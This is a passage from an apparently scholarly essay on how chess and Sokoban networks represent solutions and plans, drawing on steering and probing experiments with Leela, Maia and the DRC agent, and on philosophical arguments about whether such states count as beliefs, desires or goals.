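A layer's preference for king safety is the sum of each move's effect on king safety, weighted by the probability the layer gives that move. Suppose one move improves king safety by 20 points and another reduces it by 50. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 14 − 15 = −1. If a later layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, its preference is 18 − 5 = +13. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers gave more weight than earlier layers to the player's own king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

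Next, the researchers steered the network against this preference. For each concept and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for the concept. They averaged these changes over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares into a single direction of 768 numbers. They scaled this direction to the usual size of the layer's activations and added a multiple of it to the activations of every square. A negative multiple weakens the preference.

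The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. With this change, the share of the 10,000 ordinary puzzles that the network solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding those also in the ordinary set, it solved 71.7%. Random directions helped much less, so the effect does not come from disturbing the activations in general.

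Recovering a solution by steering does not prove that the network had already found it. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, and a network steered towards aggression will find more of them whether or not it has calculated the consequences. Sandmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that their concepts only mark captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that marked such moves more strongly tended to recover more puzzles, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relation predicted.

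A stricter test would pair each puzzle that has a sound sacrifice with a copy in which one altered piece makes the sacrifice fail. The network should play the sacrifice only where it works if steering lets it act on a solution it has already calculated, but in both positions if steering just makes it more willing to give up pieces. Tests on puzzles alone also cannot show how much steering would weaken the network's play in ordinary games, where caution is usually right.

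### Is the training target at fault?

If the search that supplies the network's training targets favored the safe move in these positions, the network would be matching those targets, and its choice would need no further explanation.

To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training games. The resulting training target gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1% and ranked it first in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of puzzles, the reading from layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was, so the last layer had made the prediction worse by the standard used to train the network.

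This rules out a bad training target for these positions, but training could still have produced the safety preference. The puzzles probably never occurred in the training games, and a preference that lowers the average error over millions of ordinary positions may make the prediction worse in a few unusual ones. The last layer improves the prediction on puzzles the network solves, since the reading from layer 13 ranks the correct move first in only 76.7% of them.

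Search also corrects most of these failures, which occur mainly when the network plays alone. The full engine plays the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can search up to 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it can search up to 2,048.

### Overruled, or never known

Sandmann and colleagues describe the network as computing the correct solution and then overriding it. On this account, part of the network computes that the queen capture wins, but a preference for safety overrides that result. The timing fits this account, since in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles the correct move still leads after the last layer's attention step and loses its lead in the final feed-forward step.

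On a more deflationary account, the network never establishes anything of the kind. Several processes raise and lower the scores of moves, and only the final totals determine which move is chosen. Suppose look-ahead adds 4 points to a sacrifice and nothing to a retreat, and a later process subtracts 3 from the sacrifice and adds 2 to the retreat. Halfway through, the sacrifice leads 4 to 0, but at the end it trails 1 to 2. A researcher who stops the calculation halfway mistakes a partial total for a choice.

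The low win probability in the puzzle position supports the deflationary account, since a player who had seen a forced mate would not expect to lose. But the value output is also computed from the last layer, so it could reflect the network's state after the override. Researchers could separate the two accounts by computing the value from earlier layers as well. In the example, they could check whether the value at layer 12, where the queen capture has 88.3%, predicts a win for Black. If it does, and if patching the later move's square removes both the high value and the capture's lead, then the network has a state that affects both the value and the move scores and that later layers overrule. If the value predicts a loss at every layer, the capture merely had a high score.

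Linguists and psychologists draw a related distinction between competence (what a person knows) and performance (what the person does on a given occasion). Noam Chomsky made it for language in the 1960s. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence and gets the verb wrong still knows the grammar, because the mistake comes from tiredness or limited memory and disappears under better conditions. Leela's network resembles this speaker in one way, because it can finish the combination once someone has played the first move.

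The comparison is also weaker because a speaker's tiredness is not part of their grammar, whereas the network learned its preference for safety from the same training as its look-ahead. The network also makes the same mistake every time it receives the position. It is hard to say why look-ahead should count as the network's competence and the safety preference as interference. (A later section considers whether that preference is anything like a desire.) The distinction would be easier to apply to a network if researchers could vary its performance without changing anything it had learned.

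### Maia at different ratings

The later Maia networks come close to this. Each takes the player's rating as an input, so researchers can change the rating while keeping the position and the weights fixed. But Maia learned to predict moves from human games, so a bad move at a low rating may be a correct prediction, whereas Leela's lost solutions are errors.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked whether Maia-2 has less knowledge available at low ratings or uses the same knowledge differently. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting but predicts the best move from some higher setting upwards. They trained linear probes to detect 172 concepts, such as a knight fork or a piece on a particular square with more attackers than defenders. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed across the 11 rating settings.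 Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest.

Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. Its convolutional layers process the board before the two transformer layers take in the rating. All 172 concepts describe the current board, so the network could have computed many of them before the rating had any effect.

In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues froze everything except the final calculation that turns activations into moves, and retrained that part to choose the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the retraining used only activations from the highest rating setting, so the retrained part had not simply adapted to the low-rating activations. Strengthening features associated with the concept, without retraining the network, raised the share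 to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

So at low ratings the activations contain enough information to find the better move. This does not show that Maia-2 computes the move and suppresses it. The researchers chose positions in which the best move deals with the concept, for example by rescuing a threatened piece, and the new final calculation could have learned that response during retraining. When they tested it on positions involving other concepts, it did worse than the original at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues also say that the rating may not normally take effect at the last step, even though they succeeded in changing the move there.

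Litman's experiments on Maia-3 suggest that some of the computation also changes with rating. At higher ratings, the network relied more on deeper attention heads. The shift was largest for forks that attack the king and queen at once. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. In the positions measured, the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, so Maia-3 reached the same move in different ways.

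One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, reaching about 30% of the total effect. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the network did the same work at low ratings and suppressed the result at the end. But the experiment measures a head's effect on the move's score, so a small effect could also mean that later layers make little use of what the head computes. Part of the shift is also general, since the depth for outright blunders increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers.

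In Leela, a strong move can take the lead inside the network and then lose it, but neither study shows this happening in Maia at a low rating. A low rating may even reduce suppression. In *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, a forum post from August 2026, Litman re-examined a Maia-3 head that had looked like a fork detector and found that it mainly lowers the scores of pointless knight moves. If a low rating weakens heads like this one, Maia would play bad moves because it had stopped suppressing them, without having found a better move first.

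## Planning learned without a built-in planner

Leela's network was trained on the results of a tree search, so its look-ahead could be a compressed copy of an algorithm that programmers wrote. The DRC agent learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search to copy. Researchers have since traced how it chooses its moves, including parts of the process down to individual weights.

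### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A Sokoban level is a small warehouse seen from above. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. The goal is to get every box onto a target. Many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block access to everything behind it. It therefore helps to plan a route before pushing any boxes.

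Each level in these experiments has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent earns 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The agent trains on 900,000 computer-generated levels and is tested on generated levels it has not seen.

The version that researchers have studied most has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If s is the agent's memory, i is the encoded board and f is one tick, then

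s(t) = f( f( f( s(t−1), i(t) ), i(t) ), i(t) )

Each move therefore comes from nine layers of computation in sequence, and the memory carries over to the next move. The memory is laid out like the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square.

After the agent takes an action a, training shifts the weights in the direction

(g − v) · ∇ log π(a)

Here g is the reward that followed, v is the reward the agent had predicted, and π(a) is the probability it gave to the action. An action that turned out better than predicted becomes more likely. The rule contains no term for plans and gives the agent no reward for forming them.

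Researchers call such an agent model-free because it has no separate component that predicts how the world will respond to an action. If it plans, it must have learned to do so from rewards. This makes it a better test of learned planning than AlphaZero, which has search built in, although the agent's designers gave it a memory shaped like the board.

### Judging the agent by its behaviour

In 2019, Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to planning. They asked whether their agent behaves as a planner should, by coping with new situations, learning from relatively few examples and doing better with more time to compute.

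After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A ResNet, a deep network without memory, solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that simulates the future with a learned model, solved 84%. When the DRC agent trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on those it had practised. For a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. Although the agent had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

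To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board does not change while the agent waits, so it gains computation but no information. The agent then solved about 5% more levels from a harder set, made up of levels a weaker agent had failed ten times in a row. A similar agent whose memory was a flat list of numbers rather than a grid did not improve.

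Block's argument about lookup tables suggests why this evidence is incomplete. Extra time would help an agent working out a route, but it might also help one whose memory needs a few steps to settle before its rules of thumb work. To tell these apart, researchers had to look for a plan in the agent's internal states.

### Reading routes from the agent's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it forms plans that influence its actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences. They turned this into a three-part test. Probes should be able to decode plans from the agent's activations, the plans should develop and improve as a planner's would, and changing a plan should change what the agent does. They applied the test to a DRC agent that had trained for 250 million steps and solved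 97.3% of new levels from the easiest set.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square. The first is whether the agent will push a box off the square later in the level and, if so, in which direction the next one will go. The second is whether the agent itself will step onto the square and, if so, from which side. Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can label a square correctly until the level is over.

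Each probe received only the 32 activations belonging to one square. The researchers scored it by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both false alarms and misses. In the middle layer, the scores were 0.91 to 0.93 for the four box directions and 0.82 to 0.83 for the agent's own movements. Probes on the raw board scored only 0.40 to 0.42 for boxes and 0.33 to 0.35 for the agent, even when they also received the square's eight neighbours. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because its activations at one square can carry information from the whole board, but those activations still contain information about future moves.

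When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action a given number of steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of routes rather than as a list of moves.

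### How plans form and change

The researchers ran the probes at every tick and watched the routes develop. Some grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets until they met, and several grew at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it suits Sokoban because boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

In one level, the decoded plan first took a box along a short route through a corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one.

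The researchers interpret these changes as the agent evaluating its plans, but they designed the levels to make plans easy to see, and seeing a plan change does not establish why it changed. Another experiment is more convincing because it tests a prediction of the spreading-search idea. In each level, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and the last box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. If a route has to grow backward from the far end before the agent can detect this problem, longer corridors should take more thinking time. Bush and colleagues used corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, and the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half the levels.

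The agent also planned routes when the researchers had removed it from the level and it could not move anything. It found another route when a wall appeared across its planned one, but it sometimes kept to a longer route when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter one. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones.

### Making the agent follow another plan

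To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They then changed its memory at selected squares by

g′ = g + w

where g is the vector of activations on a square and w is the direction that a probe had learned for a particular answer. They added the direction for "never" along the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

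| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. But their results varied widely from one set to the next, while the learned directions' results hardly varied.

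The same method could also improve the agent's play. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 levels that had a corridor it could seal by mistake. Adding the missing part of the plan to its memory let it solve many of them, still without thinking time. Extra thinking time would have had the same effect.

The agent is easy to steer in levels with one choice between two routes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on the hardest standard levels with an agent of the same design, trying to change single moves at many moments. Changing the plan for a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, but changing the plan for the agent's own path did so in only 7.1%. The box often failed to follow the edited plan when the new direction would have left it stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried all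 three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

The plans for boxes also influence behaviour in hard levels, but the evidence about the agent's own path is much weaker than it appears from the success rates above 90%. The plan for the boxes may largely determine where the agent walks. Editing one square also leaves the rest of the plan in place, and when the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

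### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. They suspected that the agent was gaining time to complete its plan.

Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, before the agent has done anything irreversible. When a circle starts, the decoded plan has an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at comparable moments. It then improves faster, by 0.96 points a step compared with 0.60. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling, for at least 30 steps, in 60% or more of the levels.

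They also trained new agents that could choose to wait, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The lower the penalty for waiting, the less these agents circled and the more they waited, but the total time they spent on both hardly changed. Some circles are probably accidents, but training seems to have taught the agent to delay when its plan is unfinished.

This also helps explain why the agent benefits from extra thinking time. In the 2024 experiments, forcing it to wait six steps raised the share of medium levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it could solve only with the extra time, when it didn't get that time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

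### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The probes' scores rose mostly within this period. The agent also began to benefit from thinking time during it, but did so reliably only once the probes could decode its plans well. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation doesn't show that the plans caused the benefit, but it would be surprising if they had nothing to do with it.

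Taufeeque and colleagues studied an agent trained for much longer, about two billion steps. Most of its gain from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps. The gain then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent learned when to stop and think.

### The plan in the weights

Probes can find a plan without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how the agent from the 2024 experiments makes its plans by studying its weights. They did not need probes to find the plan, because the agent stores it in individual channels, which they call path channels. In a box-down channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that the agent will push a box down from that square.

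The agent's three layers have 96 channels in total. The researchers inspected all of them by hand and classed 59 as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent's own movements and 29 that combine several directions. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others the period after that. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one.

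To check this classification, the researchers erased the information a group of channels had stored from the previous step. The channels could still respond to the current board, but they could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next.

| Channels whose memory the researchers erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

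The last row shows that the number of channels whose memory was erased does not by itself explain the difference. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels had a smaller but real effect, so they also contribute something.

A set of kernels links single arrows into routes. Kernels are small grids of weights through which activations on one square affect neighbouring squares at the next layer or tick. One kernel extends a box-down path to the square below, where the box would arrive. Another extends it to the square above, from which the box could have come. Weaker kernels connect different directions, so a downward path can turn right. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path. The same kernels then spread the negative values back along the path and erase it.

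### One small board by hand

In this example, a box stands on b4 in an empty five-by-five room, and its target is d2. The squares are named as on a chessboard, from a1 in the bottom left corner to e5 in the top right. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The table lists the active squares in two channels. It simplifies the process by leaving out turns and all pushes away from the target.

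| Stage | Box-down channel | Box-right channel |
|---|---|---|
| Network detects the box and target | b4, d3 | b4, c2 |
| Paths extend by one square | b4, b3, d4, d3 | b4, c4, b2, c2 |
| One path wins | b4, b3 | b2, c2 |

At the start, the box on b4 activates the directions down and right on its own square. The target on d2 activates the two squares from which one push would reach it, d3 (pushing down) and c2 (pushing right). The paths then extend by one square, forward from the box to b3 and c4, and backward from the target to d4 and b2. This completes both routes. The box can go down from b4 and b3 and then right from b2 and c2, or right from b4 and c4 and then down from d4 and d3.

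The box can't go both down and right from b4, so the two directions compete there. Each strengthens itself and weakens the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, and that each tick replaces each value with twice itself minus the other.

- After one tick, down is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and right is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- After two ticks, down is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 and right is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.
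- After three ticks, down is 1.9 and right is −0.8.

The sum stays the same while the difference triples each time, so a small lead soon determines which direction is chosen. The negative value for "right" on b4 then spreads along the losing route and erases it. In a similar position, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the real network chose "down" by the end of its second step, because its box-down channels strengthen themselves slightly more than its box-right channels do. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

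If a wall is added on b2, the downward path runs into it, and the wall produces a negative activation that spreads up through b3 to b4. "Down" then becomes weaker than the route through c4, so the network chooses c4 without first trying the dead end on the board.

Other channels turn the route into a move. To push the box down from b4, the agent has to walk down from b5, so one kernel copies the box-down path into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. Another set of channels picks out the part of the agent's path on its current square, which becomes its next move. Changing these last channels redirected the agent in about 99% of cases. Changing the path channels for boxes redirected it in 86.3%, slightly above the best result from the earlier probes.

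### Testing the explanation

An explanation of this kind should predict what happens when someone changes the network. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target took a wrong turn and hit a wall, then retreated and found the right way. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations at that wall positive, the path continued straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped paths from retreating in 85.1% of cases when applied to long-term channels and in 48.9% when applied to short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

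The researchers also tested the agent on larger boards. It had trained on boards of 10×10 squares, including the outer wall, and its final layers accept no other size, so the researchers replaced those layers with a simple probe that reads the next move from the last layer's memory. The agent then solved a 20×20 version of the level with the wrong turn, but failed on a 40×40 version because the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the kernels extend the plan, strengthening them should carry it further. Multiplying the kernels that update the agent's memory by a constant did let it solve the 40×40 level without retraining. Taufeeque and colleagues give the constant as 1.4 in their main text, but in their detailed results 1.2 solved the level, while at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.

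They also looked for the same structures in four more agents, each trained from different random weights. All four had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions, so the method of planning does not seem to be an accident of one training run. In the original agent, this competition was in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps.

### Planning, or something like it

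The DRC agent forms sequences of future moves and acts on them. Researchers disagree about whether it evaluates those sequences, as planning also requires.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan from a search, which generates several plans, predicts how each will turn out and selects the one with the highest value. They found no representation of each plan's value in the agent, and the thinking time it needed for a level didn't match the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do on that level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense. Bush and colleagues saw an agent of the same design abandon bad routes and concluded that it does evaluate its plans.

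The 2025 analysis partly reconciles these views. Targets add positive activation to a path, obstacles add negative activation, and the network selects the path with the stronger activation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is. However, the activations do not reflect a path's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because shorter routes are complete sooner.

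The researchers showed this by loading two unfinished routes into the agent's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When both routes lacked their last two squares, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter route lacked two, the agent chose the shorter one.

Activation spreads across the agent's grid in much the same way as breadth-first search, a standard search method, explores a maze. Breadth-first search explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and the first route to reach the goal is the shortest. It never scores or compares complete routes, but it is uncontroversially a search. The agent's lack of a separate value for each plan is therefore weak evidence for the sceptical view that this is only spreading activation and not planning. I think the agent plans the routes of individual boxes by a method that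 is simple but general enough to work on boards far larger than any it trained on.

The case for planning is weaker for the level as a whole. Much of Sokoban's difficulty is in ordering the pushes, since moving one box can block another. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on the next, and they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent also sometimes chooses a different plan after a small change that should not matter, such as starting one square away.

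They also found only part of a transition model, their term for knowledge of how actions change the world. The kernels encode where a push will take a box, and the negative activations rule out impossible pushes. AlphaZero's search gets much more than this from the rules of the game. Nobody has shown that the DRC agent represents the whole board as it would look after several pushes.

The agent's design also helped it learn to plan. Its memory has a place for every square, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, which is almost exactly what a spreading search on a grid needs. Guez and colleagues describe the agent as having no special structure for planning, and it did learn its method without being given a planning algorithm. But when they replaced the grid with a flat memory, the agent solved only 74% of the easiest levels.

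Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, so memory between moves may not be essential. They found early signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man as well. They regard it as an open question whether an agent of any general design can learn to plan in any environment. AlphaZero's network has grid-shaped layers like the DRC agent's, but it does not carry a plan from one move to the next. AlphaZero also plays against an opponent, so a plan that works only if nobody interferes would be of little use.

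## Whether these states amount to beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers usually explain an action by a belief and a desire together. A person takes an umbrella because they believe it will rain and want to stay dry, and neither state would be enough alone. A belief is mistaken if it does not match the world, whereas an unmet desire leads the person to try to change the world. A network that represents an attack on its queen may therefore have something like a belief without having anything like a desire.

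### Belief or signal

The value output looks most like a belief. A value of 0.6 resembles a fairly confident expectation that the player to move will win. It carries information, it can be wrong, and the search uses it to choose moves. But when the network plays without search, the move comes from the policy output alone. The two outputs share most of their layers, but the network doesn't use the value to calculate the policy. If a belief has to help cause what a system does, the value output could be a belief of the engine with search, but not of the network playing alone.

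The content of the value output is also narrower than "I will win." Self-play trains the output to predict the results of games between equal players, so it stays near 0 in a balanced position even if the opponent is a beginner. A grandmaster playing the beginner from that position would believe both that the position is equal and that the beginner will lose. The value output is a single number computed without information about the opponent, so it can correspond only to the first belief.

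Whether a state inside the layers is a belief depends on the theory of belief. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories to find out which AI systems could have mental states. For the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on such theories even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs. Lin and colleagues' experiment on Leela's BT4 network fits Stalnaker's definition well. When they copied the feature for "defended by the enemy rook" onto h7, the network gave much less probability to a checkmate on that square, which would have made sense if the rook had really defended it.

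Jerry Fodor's theory has stricter requirements. Beliefs must be true or false, they must have effects, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. Someone who believes that a rook guards h7 will avoid putting the queen there, feel less sure of winning, and perhaps try to lure the rook away. Researchers could check whether copying the feature lowers BT4's value output and raises the scores of moves that distract the rook. If the feature only lowers the score of one move, it is more like a warning light than a belief. Ruth Millikan calls states that both describe a situation and direct a response "pushmi-pullyu representations". Many states in a chess network may be of this kind.

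On some theories, the network would not clearly have beliefs, whatever such tests showed. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so a system with only the other dispositions would be a borderline case. Psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in the best scientific theory of human cognition, and a chess network is organised very differently from a human mind.

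### What a Go program knows

In *Challenge*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Filan (2021) dared researchers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The discussion soon turned to what it means for a program to know something. One participant considered a program that trains an AlphaZero-like system for a million years and then plays with it, and claimed to know more about Go than this program does at the start, but less than it will know after training.

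A commenter proposed that knowing a fact means having a mental model that matches reality fairly well and from which the fact is fairly easy to extract. The commenter argued that, by this definition, a trained AlphaZero network knows a lot about Go, much as a dog knows a lot about running, while the algorithm that trained it may know nothing. Another participant objected that the training program contains a simulator of Go, from which the rules and the winning condition are easy to extract. The commenter answered that the simulator is too simple and inflexible to count as a mental model, and that saying a sorting algorithm "knows" how to sort lists adds nothing to saying that it sorts them.

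Asking where each piece of knowledge is stored resolves part of this dispute. The rules of chess are in AlphaZero's hand-written code, so the network need not represent them exactly. If AlphaZero knows that a knight is strong on a square where pawns cannot attack it, that knowledge has to be in the network, because no programmer wrote it down. The procedure that adjusts the weights contains neither fact, since it would adjust a network for sorting photographs in the same way. If the search finds a forced checkmate after 500 simulations, the engine has information that it did not have after 100, and that information is in the search tree, not in the weights.

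The comparison with a dog raises a different problem, because a dog knows how to run but its skill is not a collection of beliefs about running. The commenter who made the comparison also warned that, in some senses of "know", the challenge would be like turning an athlete's instincts into a list of propositions. Much of what AlphaZero's network has learned may be skill of this kind. The BT4 experiment suggests that at least some of it can be divided into more specific pieces, because the researchers could change what the network registered about one pawn's defence without retraining the network.

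### Where a desire to win could be

The reward used in training is the most obvious candidate for a desire, but it may explain why the network favours certain moves without being something the network wants. For AlphaZero, the reward is the result of the game. The network never receives this result as an input, and after training the result no longer changes the weights. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but someone who wants a cake is not thinking about survival. De Font Reaulx similarly proposes treating reward signals as information about what is valuable to an agent, not as the value itself.

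The value output is a better candidate for a desire, at least in the engine, but it is closer to a belief about who will win. De Font Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and in AlphaZero's search, a higher average value makes a move more attractive in this way. But if a programmer reversed the search's preference, so that the engine favoured moves with low values on its own turns, the same network making the same predictions would help the engine lose, though the policy would keep suggesting good moves. The engine tries to win mostly because of the hand-written rule that favours high values.

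The remaining possibility is that the network itself represents a goal. It would need a state that represents some outcome and makes the network favour actions that lead to that outcome. The best example so far is the activation that spreads backward from a target square in the Sokoban agent's memory. A direct test would be to add the activation for a target at an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

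Leela's preference for safe moves is less like a desire. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each move immediately improves features such as king safety, so a habit of retreating and defending would look the same as a desire for safety. If the network wanted a safe king, it should sometimes expose the king for a move to make it safer later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a distinction between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. On one version, genuine attraction comes from reasoning about how to achieve one's basic goals, which rules out habits and compulsions. By this standard, Leela's preference looks more like a habit, because it sometimes makes Leela reject a winning move.

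### Whether AlphaZero could come to want anything else

Jebari and Lundborg (2019) use AlphaZero as their main example in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. They follow Dennett in attributing desires wherever this helps to predict behaviour, so they accept that AlphaZero has a desire to reach a winning position. But they call this desire unproductive. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in varied situations, typically by combining with beliefs to produce new desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that notices some salad will want to eat it. AlphaZero's desire can produce other desires about the game, such as a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but none about the world outside the board.

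Their argument has four steps:

1. The world can confirm or refute an agent's beliefs, but new desires can come only from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
2. A desire that concerns one domain cannot produce a desire that reaches beyond it.
3. To be a general agent, a system needs desires that apply across many domains.
4. AlphaZero therefore cannot become a general agent by itself, however good it gets at chess.

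*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* disputes the first step, that desires come only from earlier desires. If that were true, it is hard to see how a system could acquire its first one. According to the reply, an agent can gain a desire by working out that one thing would help it get another, or through some process that modifies the agent itself. A network that learns the video game StarCraft starts with random weights and no desires, and ends up wanting to win because training has changed its weights.

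Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training is an outside influence, which they allow. But this answer makes the conclusion much less interesting, because training produced everything in AlphaZero that programmers did not write. The *Reply* also points out that we can describe the network and its training procedure as two systems or as one. If they are one system, the new desires arise inside it.

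The conclusion still seems right about AlphaZero, for a simpler reason. Its inputs describe only board positions and its outputs are only moves, so more training of the same kind could not give it a desire about anything else.

The claim that AlphaZero's desire is so narrow is also hard to test. Jebari and Lundborg say that if AlphaZero wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play. But AlphaZero has no information about people and no way of contacting them, so it would behave the same way whether it wanted to win chess matches or only to reach winning positions. Its behaviour does not require the broader description, but does not rule it out either.

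### Desire and agency from reward

On some theories, learning from reward is the essence of desire. Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) connects desire with motivation, pleasure and reward, and treats reward as fundamental. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reconstructs the argument as follows. To reward someone is to give them something they desire, so if we can learn what reward is from the science of reinforcement learning, as the argument holds, we can also learn what desire is. The reviewer objects that the argument uses "reward" in two senses. In ordinary life, a reward is something a person has earned or knowingly worked for, and it changes later behaviour because the person expects more of the same. A signal that adjusts connections in a network need not involve any of this.

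Schroeder's theory would also imply that AlphaZero's desire belongs to the network and the training program together. Only the training program registers a win and uses it to adjust the weights, so if desire is the state that drives this learning, it ends when training ends. That would be odd, because the finished engine pursues wins in the same way as it did on the last day of training.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning can produce agents with goals, and that they remain agents after their weights stop changing. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which an agent learns to respond to its surroundings through internal states that carry information about them. This theory is too broad, because a network that labels photographs does the same, and nobody would call it an agent. Butlin therefore adds that the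 learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system comes to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later.

One of Butlin's examples is a program that learned Atari games by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It corrects each estimate by

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a game gives one point for opening a door, which requires a key. Once the program has learned that opening the door is worth 1, the correction for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Picking up the key earns nothing itself, but it becomes attractive because of what follows.

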